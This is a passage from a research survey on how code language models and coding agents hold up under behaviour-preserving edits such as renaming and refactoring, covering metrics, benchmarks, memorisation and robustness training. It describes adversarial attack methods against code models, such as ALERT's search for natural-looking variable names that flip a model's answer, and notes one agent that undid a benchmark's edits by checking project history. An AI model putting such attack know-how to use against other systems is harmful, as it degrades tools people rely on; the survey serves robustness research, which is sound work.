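A worst-case score counts a program as solved only if the model gets every edited version right. Only program 1 passes, so the score is 20%. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this score Robust Pass and computes it over several random versions of the same kind of edit. Its Robust Drop is the loss as a share of the original accuracy, here (80 − 20)/80 = 75%.

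The attack success rate starts from the answers that were right at first:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{right answers that some edit turns wrong}}{\text{all answers that were right at first}}$$

Here the rate is 3/4, or 75%. An attacker who tried only renaming would get 1/4, so the rate depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches as well as on the model.

Renaming has no average effect in the table because it makes the model's answer for program 3 wrong and its answer for program 5 right. Real models also gain some correct answers and lose others. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two models on code that describes hardware. Giving identifiers neutral names raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, even though 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

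Worst-case scores can be low even when the edits have no effect, because many models' outputs vary from run to run. A model that is right 90% of the time, however the program is written, will get all ten versions of it right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A low worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs on the original program.

### ALERT, CodeAttack and ReCode

ALERT, from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, searches for new variable names that change a model's answer but look natural to a programmer. It renames only local variables and works in four steps:

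1. Hide each variable's name, let CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT suggest replacements, and keep the 30 whose hidden states are most similar to the original's.
2. Rank the variables by how much the model's confidence in the right answer falls when their names are hidden.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked variable, use whichever new name lowers that confidence most, and continue until the answer changes or the variables run out.
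4. If the answer still hasn't changed, search combinations of new names with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising ones.

In one example, renaming `buffer` to `queue` was enough to change the answer. Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked and gave them close to 4 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2 for an earlier method that picked names at random. The attack success rates on models fine-tuned for three tasks were:

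| Task | Accuracy before the attack | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this function have a vulnerability? | 64% | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Do these two functions do the same thing? | 97% | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Who wrote this file? | 89–90% | 35.8% | 61.5% |

The first task overstates the problem, because a model that is right only 64% of the time on a yes-or-no question is probably unsure about many of its right answers. In the third, variable names are evidence of who wrote the code, so it is reasonable for them to affect the answer. The second task is the fairest test. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) later measured an average success rate of only 20.32% for ALERT across its three tasks, so these rates don't carry over well between experiments.

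*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) reported much higher success rates, from 83% to 99.5%, on translating, repairing and summarising code. Its method can replace keywords, types and operators as well as names, and counts an attack as successful when the output's quality score falls far enough. Many of these edits don't preserve behaviour. When three people checked a sample, only 60% of the edited Java programs, 70% of the C# and 76% of the Python were syntactically correct. One edit changed a C# parameter's type from `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in type. A model that faithfully translated the altered program would also lose points, because the scoring compared its output with a translation of the original. CodeAttack shows that small changes can have large effects, but it doesn't measure robustness to edits that leave behaviour unchanged.

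ReCode tested code generation and, unlike the other two methods, used random edits instead of searching for harmful ones. Wang and colleagues applied more than 30 kinds of edit to the English description, the function's name, the layout, or a partial solution that the model had to complete, then ran the generated code against tests. In one case, CodeGen-16B correctly wrote a function called `remove_lowercase`, which deletes lowercase letters. After they changed the name to `removeLowercase`, it wrote code that converts the text to lowercase.

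In this study, models were most sensitive to edits to the code's syntax, and larger models and more varied training data could improve worst-case results. However, the "syntax" category includes renaming variables, so the first finding doesn't show whether models were more sensitive to changes in names or in structure.

### Checking that behaviour stays the same

Even a standard edit meant to preserve behaviour can change what a program does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases in large Python projects. The try-catch edit below is one of eight in *HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026), a test of program repair in Java.

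| Edit | When it can change behaviour |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | The program looks up its own variables by name as it runs |
| Turn `a + b` into `b + a` | `a` and `b` are strings, so the order matters |
| Rewrite a `for` loop using `iter` and `next` | The project defines its own function with one of those names |
| Add a method that nothing calls | A framework inspects every method in the class |
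| Wrap a line in `try` with an empty `catch` | The line throws an exception, which the new code hides |

Such cases are rare, but an edited repository can contain thousands of changes. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits wherever possible in three projects, and the outcomes of the roughly 43,000 tests didn't change. This is good evidence that the edits preserved behaviour, although the tests may not cover all of it.

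### Predicting a program's output

Output prediction is a strict test because each program and input has one right answer, which the names of local variables don't affect. Spiess and colleagues used CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They made four kinds of structural edit: swapping operands, swapping the branches of an `if`, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and adding dead code, which never runs. Separately, they replaced the identifiers with common names from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names were familiar but usually irrelevant. These are the results for seven of their 14 models:

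| Model | Original | Structural edits | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 62.6% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

The open reasoning models' scores mostly fell less than GPT-5.2's, but they also started lower. Nemotron 14B lost 16% of its original score on structural edits, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. A model can have a near-perfect score and keep almost all of it, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

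Other studies of output prediction have also found that such edits can lower accuracy. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found lower accuracy on two sets of Java programs after renaming, adding dead code, and more heavily rewriting control flow and function calls. Mahmud and colleagues cite a similar result from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025).

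### Repairing a bug after one rename

Rabbi and Yang found some of the largest relative losses. They edited small Java programs with known bugs and gave them to five models fine-tuned for repair. A bug counted as fixed if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests, a measure called Pass@10. Renaming a single local variable, with a natural-looking name chosen by ALERT's method, cut this score by more than half:

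| Model | Reported Pass@10 | Reported fall | Bugs fixed out of 100, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 14.5 → 6.5 | 55% | 17 → 7 |
| PLBART large | 21.9 → 9.9 | 55% | 28 → 11 |
| CodeT5 small | 19.4 → 8.3 | 57% | 24 → 9 |
| CodeT5 base | 24.8 → 12.3 | 51% | 33 → 14 |
| CodeT5 large | 23.7 → 11.5 | 51% | 31 → 13 |

The last column corrects an apparent mistake in the published scores. Another edit in the same paper applied to only seven bugs, but its reported scores include 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%, which are not possible shares of seven. They equal 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, as if someone had divided the number of fixed bugs by the total number of bugs plus the number fixed. All ten scores in the table fit this formula. When recalculated from the counts it implies, the falls are slightly larger, between 58% and 63%, and still have no clear link with model size.

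Using the same method to rename a parameter changed the reported scores by less than 6%. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on local names to locate the bug, but this doesn't explain why parameter names matter so little. PLBART and CodeT5 are small models from 2021, so these results are weak evidence about current repair tools.

### Coding agents in edited repositories

Coding agents might be less sensitive to edits because they can search a project, run its tests and correct their own mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues tested this on 54 tasks from real Python projects. They paired each of four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) with each of two scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Each pair attempted every task 20 times in the original project and once in each of 20 randomly edited versions. Repeating the runs on the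 original project lets the effect of the edits be separated from ordinary variation between runs.

With two benchmarks, this gave 16 set-ups. The success rate fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 percentage points, and six of these falls were statistically significant. Agents' costs rose more consistently. On the tasks that agents solved in one benchmark, costs rose in every set-up, by up to 23%.

No model was consistently the most robust. On one of the two benchmarks, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.2 with the other. Claude Opus 4.5, using the same scaffold on both benchmarks, lost 1.8 points on one and 6.7 on the other, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the larger loss.

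Some failures had little to do with understanding what the code does. Two of the 14 edits insert dead code containing words from the bug report, and in one run Opus searched for such a word and found the dead code. Another agent noticed the odd code, checked the project's history and undid the edits. These results measure how well an agent navigates a project as much as how well it understands a program.

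Newer models can lose much more on a harder task. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, asked agents to find a known flaw in a C or C++ project and write an input that triggers it. They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in nine combinations with different scaffolds. They compared six simple edits, such as removing comments and renaming identifiers, with 21 refactorings, which are reorganisations of the kind developers make during normal work:

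| | Original | Simple edits | Refactorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, nine combinations | 32.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex scaffold | 63.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% |

The refactorings also lowered the success rates of stronger models. Claude Mythos 5.2 lost 55% of its original success rate, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded less often on the refactored code than on the original when given four times the budget.

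One likely reason for the larger losses is that Zhu and colleagues told the agents not to compile or run the project, so the agents had to rely on reading the code. The sample was also small. Most success rates are multiples of 3.3 points, which fits ten tasks with three attempts each. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form, which could exaggerate its losses. However, its success rate fell by a similar amount, from 66.7% to 36.6%, on eight tasks chosen at random.

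Some of the refactorings also change behaviour slightly. In a manual check of 63 edited versions, five handled missing values differently from the original.

### Renaming compared with structural edits

Neither renaming nor structural editing is consistently more harmful. Across the 14 models in Spiess and colleagues' study, structural edits lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points and renaming by 4.3. Structural edits did more damage in eight models and renaming in six. In the repair test, converting a loop lowered the reported scores by 5% to 17%, and renaming a local variable was far more harmful.

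GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in Zhu and colleagues' test depended heavily on the edit. It fell from 63.3% to 53.3% when they removed comments, to 46.7% when they added dead code and to 30.0% when they renamed identifiers. Refactoring the code lowered it less than renaming did, to an average of 36.8%. A language model had chosen the new names, which Zhu and colleagues found more misleading than names produced by fixed rules.

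The damage from simple edits was easier to undo than the damage from refactorings. When the agent was told which edit had been applied and could rewrite the project before looking for the flaw, it recovered an average of 25.9 points on simple edits but only 3.5 on refactorings.

The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. One of the most harmful refactorings, which changes how C++ code manages memory, typically touched 368 lines, while a much less harmful one touched more than 7,000. In the hardware study, adding redundant parentheses made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong and 27.0% of the other's, more than renaming did. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* does not establish the cause, but suggests that it could be how the code splits into tokens or the models' familiarity with a certain style.

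Another approach is to change what the program does and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Spiess and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hooda and colleagues that made such edits, such as flipping branches, and found that models were especially sensitive to changes in control flow. Similarly, when Ahmed and colleagues swapped two branches, GraphCodeBERT often failed to reverse `<` correctly. A model can therefore be inconsistent about control flow even when the variable names stay the same.

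### When is it reasonable to rely on a name?

A changed output isn't always a mistake. In ReCode, for example, the function's name is part of the request, so it should affect the code the model writes.

Relying on names can make sense even when they have no effect on the right answer. Suppose a model has to choose between two equally likely answers. Its reading of the code favours answer A and is right 80% of the time, while the variable's name points to B and such names are right 95% of the time. If the two clues are independent, the odds in favour of B are

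$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.80/0.20} = \frac{19}{4}$$

or about 83%. A model that follows the name here is using its evidence well, and it will fail whenever someone deliberately chooses a misleading one.

This defence is weaker for output prediction, where the program and its input fully determine the answer. A model that could execute the code reliably would not need the names. Sensitivity to names therefore suggests that the model cannot reliably work out what the code does, which is a weakness even if using the names is a sensible response to it. A drop in accuracy after neutral renaming is also harder to blame on misleading evidence, because a name such as `v0` only removes a clue, while calling a sum `largest` adds a false one.

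### Memorised benchmarks

A model may also fail on an edited program because it had memorised the answer to the original. GPT-5.2's results on CruxEval look suspicious for this reason. Spiess and colleagues changed several things one at a time, and accuracy fell to about the same level every time:

| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% |
| The program's structure | 76.4% |
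| The names | 75.8% |
| The inputs | 79.6% |
| Only the instructions in the prompt | 76.2% |

In the last row, the programs and inputs were unchanged, and the new prompt only told the model to pay attention to types and to consider that the code might raise an exception. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did slightly better with this prompt. GPT-5.2 did worse, partly because it predicted exceptions that didn't occur, but Spiess and colleagues could not explain most of the fall.

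With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 was equally accurate on the original inputs and on new ones. The simplest reading is that its real ability under these settings was about 76% to 80%, and that its 99% accuracy depended on the exact combination of benchmark and prompt, both of which were public. If so, the edits themselves may have reduced accuracy only slightly. Testing the edited programs with the new prompt would settle this, but the study didn't do this.

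In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) use sensitivity to edits as a measure of memorisation. For tasks that take code as input, they gave random names to more and more variables and recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data.

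That result is hard to interpret. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the edited version. They add that a model that has seen many copies of a program may tolerate small changes to it, so low sensitivity doesn't rule out memorisation. On a yes-or-no task such as CVEFixes, a model that always gives the same answer would appear perfectly robust.

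Memorisation may explain some of the results in which models appear most robust. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, had models translate deliberately obscured programs into Python. GPT-4.1's success rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. The programs were solutions to HumanEval, a widely copied set of 164 problems. A model that recognised a problem could write the Python solution from memory without understanding the obscured code.

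## Are models with more structural knowledge more robust?

If structural knowledge makes models more robust to behaviour-preserving edits, models with better probe scores should lose less performance when someone renames a variable or rewrites a loop. Existing models don't follow this pattern consistently. Retraining can make a model more robust, but researchers have rarely checked whether it also makes the model encode more structure.

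### CodeBERT against GraphCodeBERT

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT allow the closest comparison, because GraphCodeBERT started from CodeBERT's weights and then trained on data flow. Yang and colleagues' ALERT renaming attacks succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection (by 23 points) and on identifying a file's author (by 26 points), but less often on clone detection (by 20 points).

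Structural knowledge is an unlikely cause of these gaps. GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeBERT was at most 0.01 on AST-Probe's trees and about three points on Anand and colleagues' data-flow test. Such a small difference could hardly change attack success that much, let alone in both directions. It seems more likely that fine-tuning made each model rely on names to a different degree in each task.

### Reordered programs and renamed functions

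Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, compared four fine-tuned models that had learned about structure in different ways. Two of their attacks list a program's tokens in the order in which an algorithm visits the syntax tree, either depth-first or breadth-first. The table gives F1 for clone detection and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, for translation between Java and C#:

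| Model | Translation, original | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Clones, original | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 76.6 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| PLBART | 80.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| CodeT5 | 82.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| UniXcoder | 76.6 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 91.4 | 82.1 | 88.5 |

UniXcoder was the most robust model on translation, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because its pretraining uses syntax trees directly. But it also lost the most performance on depth-first clone detection, and in Ma and colleagues' probes it encoded links between statements worst of all the models. Its robustness on translation may instead come from more exposure to unusual token orders in pretraining.

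The reordered text is also no longer a program. In Chen and colleagues' example, the depth-first version is the original function backwards, starting with `x return` and ending with `max2 def`. A model that fails to translate this may still handle a rewritten loop well. A third attack deletes a random part of the tree, which usually changes what the program does.

Only the fourth attack, which replaces the function's name with a random word, leaves the function's logic unchanged. It lowered PLBART's translation score by 20.6 BLEU points and the other three models' scores by between 3.1 and 4.3. Chen and colleagues attribute CodeT5's good results to pretraining on data flow, but none of CodeT5's four training tasks, described earlier, uses data flow.

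This attack may not have reached every program. If the expected answer was unchanged, as the paper reports, a faithful translation would contain the new name and could never match the reference exactly. Yet CodeT5 still matched it exactly in 61.8% of cases, down from 66.5%. On summarising Java, GraphCodeBERT scored 18.72 both before and after the attack, while its score for PHP fell from 25.4 to 14.7, so many of the Java functions may have kept their names.

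### Training on broken data flow

A model that relies more on data flow could be more vulnerable when the data flow is wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Structural Information*, Sun, Chen and colleagues randomly swapped identifiers in the fine-tuning data for the same four models. In `sum_list`, this might turn `total = total + v` into `v = values + total`, which breaks the links between variables.

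GraphCodeBERT lost the most on translation, 18.5 BLEU points (from 77.5 to 59.0), compared with 7.0 for UniXcoder, 6.2 for PLBART and 4.1 for CodeT5. It is the only one of the four that receives a data-flow graph as input, so the swaps would have given it false graphs to learn from. Its large loss might therefore mean that it uses data flow more than the others. A simpler explanation is that GraphCodeBERT is only an encoder, so for translation it needs a decoder that has had no pretraining and would have learned entirely from damaged programs.

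Training on the damaged programs barely affected clone detection. CodeT5 scored 95.2 after training on them and 95.0 after training on the originals, so learning this task evidently doesn't require correct data flow in the examples. Knowing a structure can't do much to make a model robust on a task that doesn't need that structure.

Sun and colleagues then repaired some of the damage by training on a selected 10% of the examples. They added data-flow edges to each program's syntax tree and chose programs whose trees had long paths between nodes. GraphCodeBERT's score for translating Java to C# rose by 7.4 points, compared with 0.2 points after training on a random 10%. But larger programs generally have longer paths, so the benefit may come from their size. A random sample of equally large programs would be a better comparison.

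### Giving a model the syntax tree

Pretrained models differ in many ways at once, but a researcher can train two similar networks from scratch and give only one of them the tree. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, did this with six-layer transformers. They applied 27 kinds of edit to Java and 24 to Python, most of which preserve behaviour. (Deleting print statements, for one, does not.)

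They also compared two ways of telling a network where each token is. Absolute encoding numbers the positions from the start, so an added line changes the number of every later token. Relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens, which changes only if the new line falls between them. The table shows the relative drop in code completion scores, with Java first and Python second:

| Edit | Tokens, absolute | Tokens, relative | Tree, absolute |
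|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a loop or branch | 0.8% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 0.5% | −0.2% / 0.1% |
| Add or delete statements | 10.6% / 12.5% | 5.4% / 3.7% | 3.3% / 1.6% |
| Rename variables or functions | 9.5% / 8.7% | 9.8% / 8.5% | 8.8% / 6.2% |
| All edits | 4.5% / 5.1% | 3.7% / 3.1% | 2.6% / 2.0% |

The tree helps mainly with added and deleted statements. For these edits, switching the token network to relative positions, without adding a tree, closes 72% of its gap with the tree network in Java and 81% in Python. Renaming is almost as harmful with the tree as without it, which is expected because the tree's leaves still contain the names.

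The benefit also varies with the task and language. In code search, the tree reduced the loss caused by added and deleted statements from 26.8% to 4.4% in Java, but only from 23.3% to 22.8% in Python.

An earlier comparison found no general advantage for trees. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, had two networks predict the names of Java functions. One, seq2seq, reads tokens, while the other, code2seq, reads paths between leaves of the syntax tree. They chose the text of each edit to do as much damage as possible:

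| Edit | Loss of F1, seq2seq | Loss of F1, code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrap code in `try`/`catch` | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Insert a print statement | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Rename a parameter | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The original F1 was 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq. Code2seq, the tree-based network, was more robust to dead code but less robust to print statements and renamed parameters. Both studies also concern networks that receive the tree as input, so they don't test whether a model that has learned the tree structure without being given it is more robust.

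### Why comparing models settles little

Even a consistent ranking of pretrained models would be hard to interpret. CodeT5 and UniXcoder, for example, differ in architecture and training objectives as well as in how much structure they encode. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

Another problem is that researchers usually probe a pretrained model but attack a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can remove some of the structure that the probe found. In Troshin and Chirkova's experiments, the largest losses came from fine-tuning on clone detection and defect prediction, both common targets for attacks. So the probe score may describe knowledge that the attacked model no longer has. Unlike most probing work, *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) also follows a model's layers through fine-tuning.

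*Attacking Pre-Trained Language Models of Code with Multi-level Linguistic Representations* avoids the mismatch. Its published code fine-tunes CodeBERT to find vulnerable C functions, probes every layer of the fine-tuned model, and then attacks CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Two of the eight probing tasks concern surface properties such as the program's length. Three concern structure: the number of identifiers, the number of control statements and the width of the syntax tree. The other three test whether the probe can detect a rewritten `switch` statement, `for` loop or `while` loop.

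It's unclear how those last three tasks relate to robustness. A high score means the hidden states still distinguish the edited program from the original. That difference could change the model's answer, or it could have no effect on the later layers. The experiment also uses the probes to identify which layers matter, and doesn't compare models that encode more structure with models that encode less.

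Such a comparison would need many models. Suppose a study finds a correlation of $r = 0.7$ between probe score and robustness across seven models. The usual confidence interval comes from transforming the correlation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.867, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.5$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is $0.867 \pm 1.96 \times 0.5$, or −0.113 to 1.847, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.11 to 0.95. The data would be consistent with an almost perfect relationship or with none. With four models, as in Chen and colleagues' study, even a correlation of 0.95 would have an interval that includes zero.

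The formula also assumes the models are independent. GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT clearly aren't, and many other code models share training data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Training against the worst edit

A training experiment can start from one model and change only how it is trained. Ideally, researchers would measure both robustness and probe scores with and without the new training, but none of the studies below was designed to measure probe scores.

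Adversarial training shows a model harmful edits while it learns. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a program, $y$ is the right answer, $w$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model does badly. $\mathcal{Q}^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ allowed edits. The inner part finds the sequence $q$ that produces the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the edited program. If renaming `total` raised the loss on `sum_list` to 1.1 and adding dead code raised it to 0.6, the model would train on the renamed version.

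The inner search is expensive. With eight kinds of edit, there are 8 possible sequences of length one but 32,768 of length five, before choosing any new names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues made it manageable in three ways:

1. They applied the edits before training and left holes where new names or text would go.
2. During training, they used the gradient of the loss to estimate which token in each hole would do the most harm, which avoids trying every token.
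3. They trained only against single edits.

One study reports that adversarial training made two kinds of network more robust, and that training against one edit also protected them against longer sequences of edits. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) used adversarial training for type prediction and improved robustness by 15% while keeping accuracy high. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) later extended the approach to pretrained code models.

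A model can lower its worst-case loss by learning to ignore whatever the edits change, so a lower loss doesn't show that it has learned more structure. A model that ignores print statements, for instance, is unaffected by inserted ones. Bielik and Vechev reduced the number of places in a program that affect the prediction, so some of their gain in robustness may come from the model using less of the program.

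The protection can also be specific to the edit. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on both original and attacked programs, without searching for the worst edit. PLBART's translation score on programs with renamed functions rose from 60.1 to 81.2, slightly above its original score on unedited code. CodeT5's score on depth-first programs rose from 8.7 to 46.9. Translating these backwards programs is presumably a skill CodeT5 learned for this one format. The training didn't always help, since UniXcoder's F1 for detecting clones in depth-first programs fell from 82.1 to 65.3.

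### Pulling equivalent programs together

Another method acts directly on hidden states. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, continued the pretraining of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and two related encoders with a method called InvPT. It uses six edits, which rename variables, convert loops in either direction, rewrite increments such as `x++` in two ways, and swap the branches of an `if`. Alongside masked language modelling, the model learns to give equivalent programs similar vectors. For program $i$, this part of the loss is:

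$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

The vector $z_i$ summarises the program and has length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. $P(i)$ contains the other versions of the same program in the batch, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose `sum_list` has a similarity of 0.8 to its `while` version and 0.6 to an unrelated program, the only other one in the batch. The fraction is then $e^8/(e^8+e^6)$, or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the unrelated program were as similar to `sum_list` as the `while` version is, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

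Standard contrastive training matches each program with one other and treats everything else in the batch as different. If the batch also contained a renamed `sum_list`, this training would push it away. InvPT counts every version of a program as a match, and He and colleagues found that this accounts for most of the improvement.

InvPT improved results on edited programs for every combination of model and dataset tested. The median gain was 8.1 percentage points on clone detection and 3.6 on code classification. Accuracy on the original programs stayed the same or improved. Results also improved on C and C++, even though the extra pretraining used only Java and Python.

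InvPT recovered only part of the accuracy that the models had lost, and the test programs used the same six kinds of edit as in training. He and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to these edits.

The method also doesn't establish what the vectors encode. All six edits preserve the names of called functions, most numbers and most text strings. A model could use these alone to recognise two versions of a program and pass the robustness test without following the program's data flow. A data-flow probe might then score no higher than before. A simple way to check this would be to run the probes from earlier sections on each encoder before and after InvPT.

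### Learning to write equivalent programs

The training method in *SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding because the model has to produce the equivalent program itself. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing code that compiles and gives the same test results as the original. A second stage trains it to edit code according to instructions. The comparison model is trained only on editing, for the same total number of steps.

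The abstract reports that SemRep was 6.7% more robust to behaviour-preserving edits than this comparison model. On EditBench, a test of code editing, SemRep raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 53.7% to 57.4%. These percentages fit a benchmark of 108 tasks, which would make the difference four tasks in a single run. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved more, from 23.1% to 32.4%.

Writing a correct equivalent program seems to require more understanding than recognising one. However, the reward as printed doesn't require the new program to differ from the original, so a model could get the full reward by copying its input. SemRep also has the model write an equivalent program before making the requested edit. Adding only this step to the comparison model raised its EditBench score to 56.5%, which is most of the gain for QwQ-32B. That improvement can't come from new structural knowledge in the weights, because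 they didn't change.

### A network that cannot depend on names

For renaming, a network's design can guarantee robustness. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, built a transformer that processes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol, such as a variable. In each copy, one marker replaces the chosen symbol and a second marker replaces all the others. For `total = total + v`, the two copies would be:

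```
copy for total:   THIS  = THIS  + OTHER
copy for v:       OTHER = OTHER + THIS
```

The same weights process every copy. The network shares information between copies by averaging their hidden states, except that each symbol's own positions keep the state from its own copy. Renaming `total` to `largest` changes which name belongs to the first copy but none of the calculations. Işık and Li prove that if $f$ renames the symbols and $M$ is the network, then

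$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x))$$

so the output changes only by the same renaming.

The guarantee holds for any weights, so even an untrained network of this kind is perfectly consistent under renaming. Robustness to renaming therefore doesn't require learned knowledge of structure. The design does provide one piece of structural information, because each copy marks every place where a variable occurs. But it doesn't mark which assignment supplied the value at each place, so the network would still have to learn data flow.

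Işık and Li measure consistency by renaming an input in several ways, undoing the renaming in each output, and counting how many different answers remain. If five versions produce two different answers, the score is $1 - (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$. A network that always gave the same wrong answer would score 1, so accuracy needs a separate test. They tested the design on copying and logic problems but not on program code. It outperformed GPT-5.2 on one task. Ordinary code would be harder for it, because names like `total` often carry useful information that this network would discard.

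A correction to the final scores could also reduce a model's reliance on names. Suppose a model reads the version of `sum_list` with `largest` and gives "maximum" a score of 2.0 and "sum" a score of 1.5. A second model, which receives only the names, gives the same two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.1. Subtracting the second model's scores from the first's leaves 0.8 for "maximum" and 1.4 for "sum", so the answer changes to "sum", which is correct. The subtraction doesn't change the first model's hidden states, so a probe would give the same result as before.

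### Two precedents from English

Research on English models has come closer to connecting adversarial training with structural knowledge. Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, either normally or adversarially. The adversarial version added small, harmful changes to the word vectors, using the same min-max idea. Linear probes then tried to recover each sentence's syntax tree from the last layer. Before fine-tuning, the score was 79.3:

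| Fine-tuned to classify | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries by category | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Sentences as subjective or objective | 72.7 | 74.8 |
| News by topic | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Film reviews as positive or negative | 66.6 | 74.2 |

Normal and adversarial fine-tuning both lowered BERT's syntax score, but adversarial fine-tuning lowered it less. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that normal fine-tuning makes the model concentrate on a few influential words, such as those expressing a reviewer's opinion, while adversarial training limits the influence of any single word. A code model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities might likewise concentrate on a few telling names.

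This result may depend partly on how Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the size of the harmful changes. They picked the size that gave the best results on a separate grammar test, which gave the method an advantage in preserving syntax. The adversarially trained models also mostly stayed closer to the original BERT in how they predicted hidden words. Any method that keeps a model close to its starting point might preserve syntax equally well, and fine-tuning with smaller steps would test this. In the study's one test on altered text, which shuffled the words of each sentence, the adversarially trained models were less accurate than the normal ones. The researchers take this as a sign that these models are more sensitive to word order. The study didn't test changes that preserve meaning, so it measured syntax but not the kind of robustness that the code studies measure.

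La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested the robustness of the probed knowledge itself. They replaced words with others of the same part of speech, which mostly preserved the sentence's syntax, and ran syntax probes on both versions. For each sentence, they measured the largest drop in probe performance that a limited number of replacements could cause, then averaged these drops over many sentences. BERT was about as fragile as Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Deeper layers were no more robust than shallow ones.

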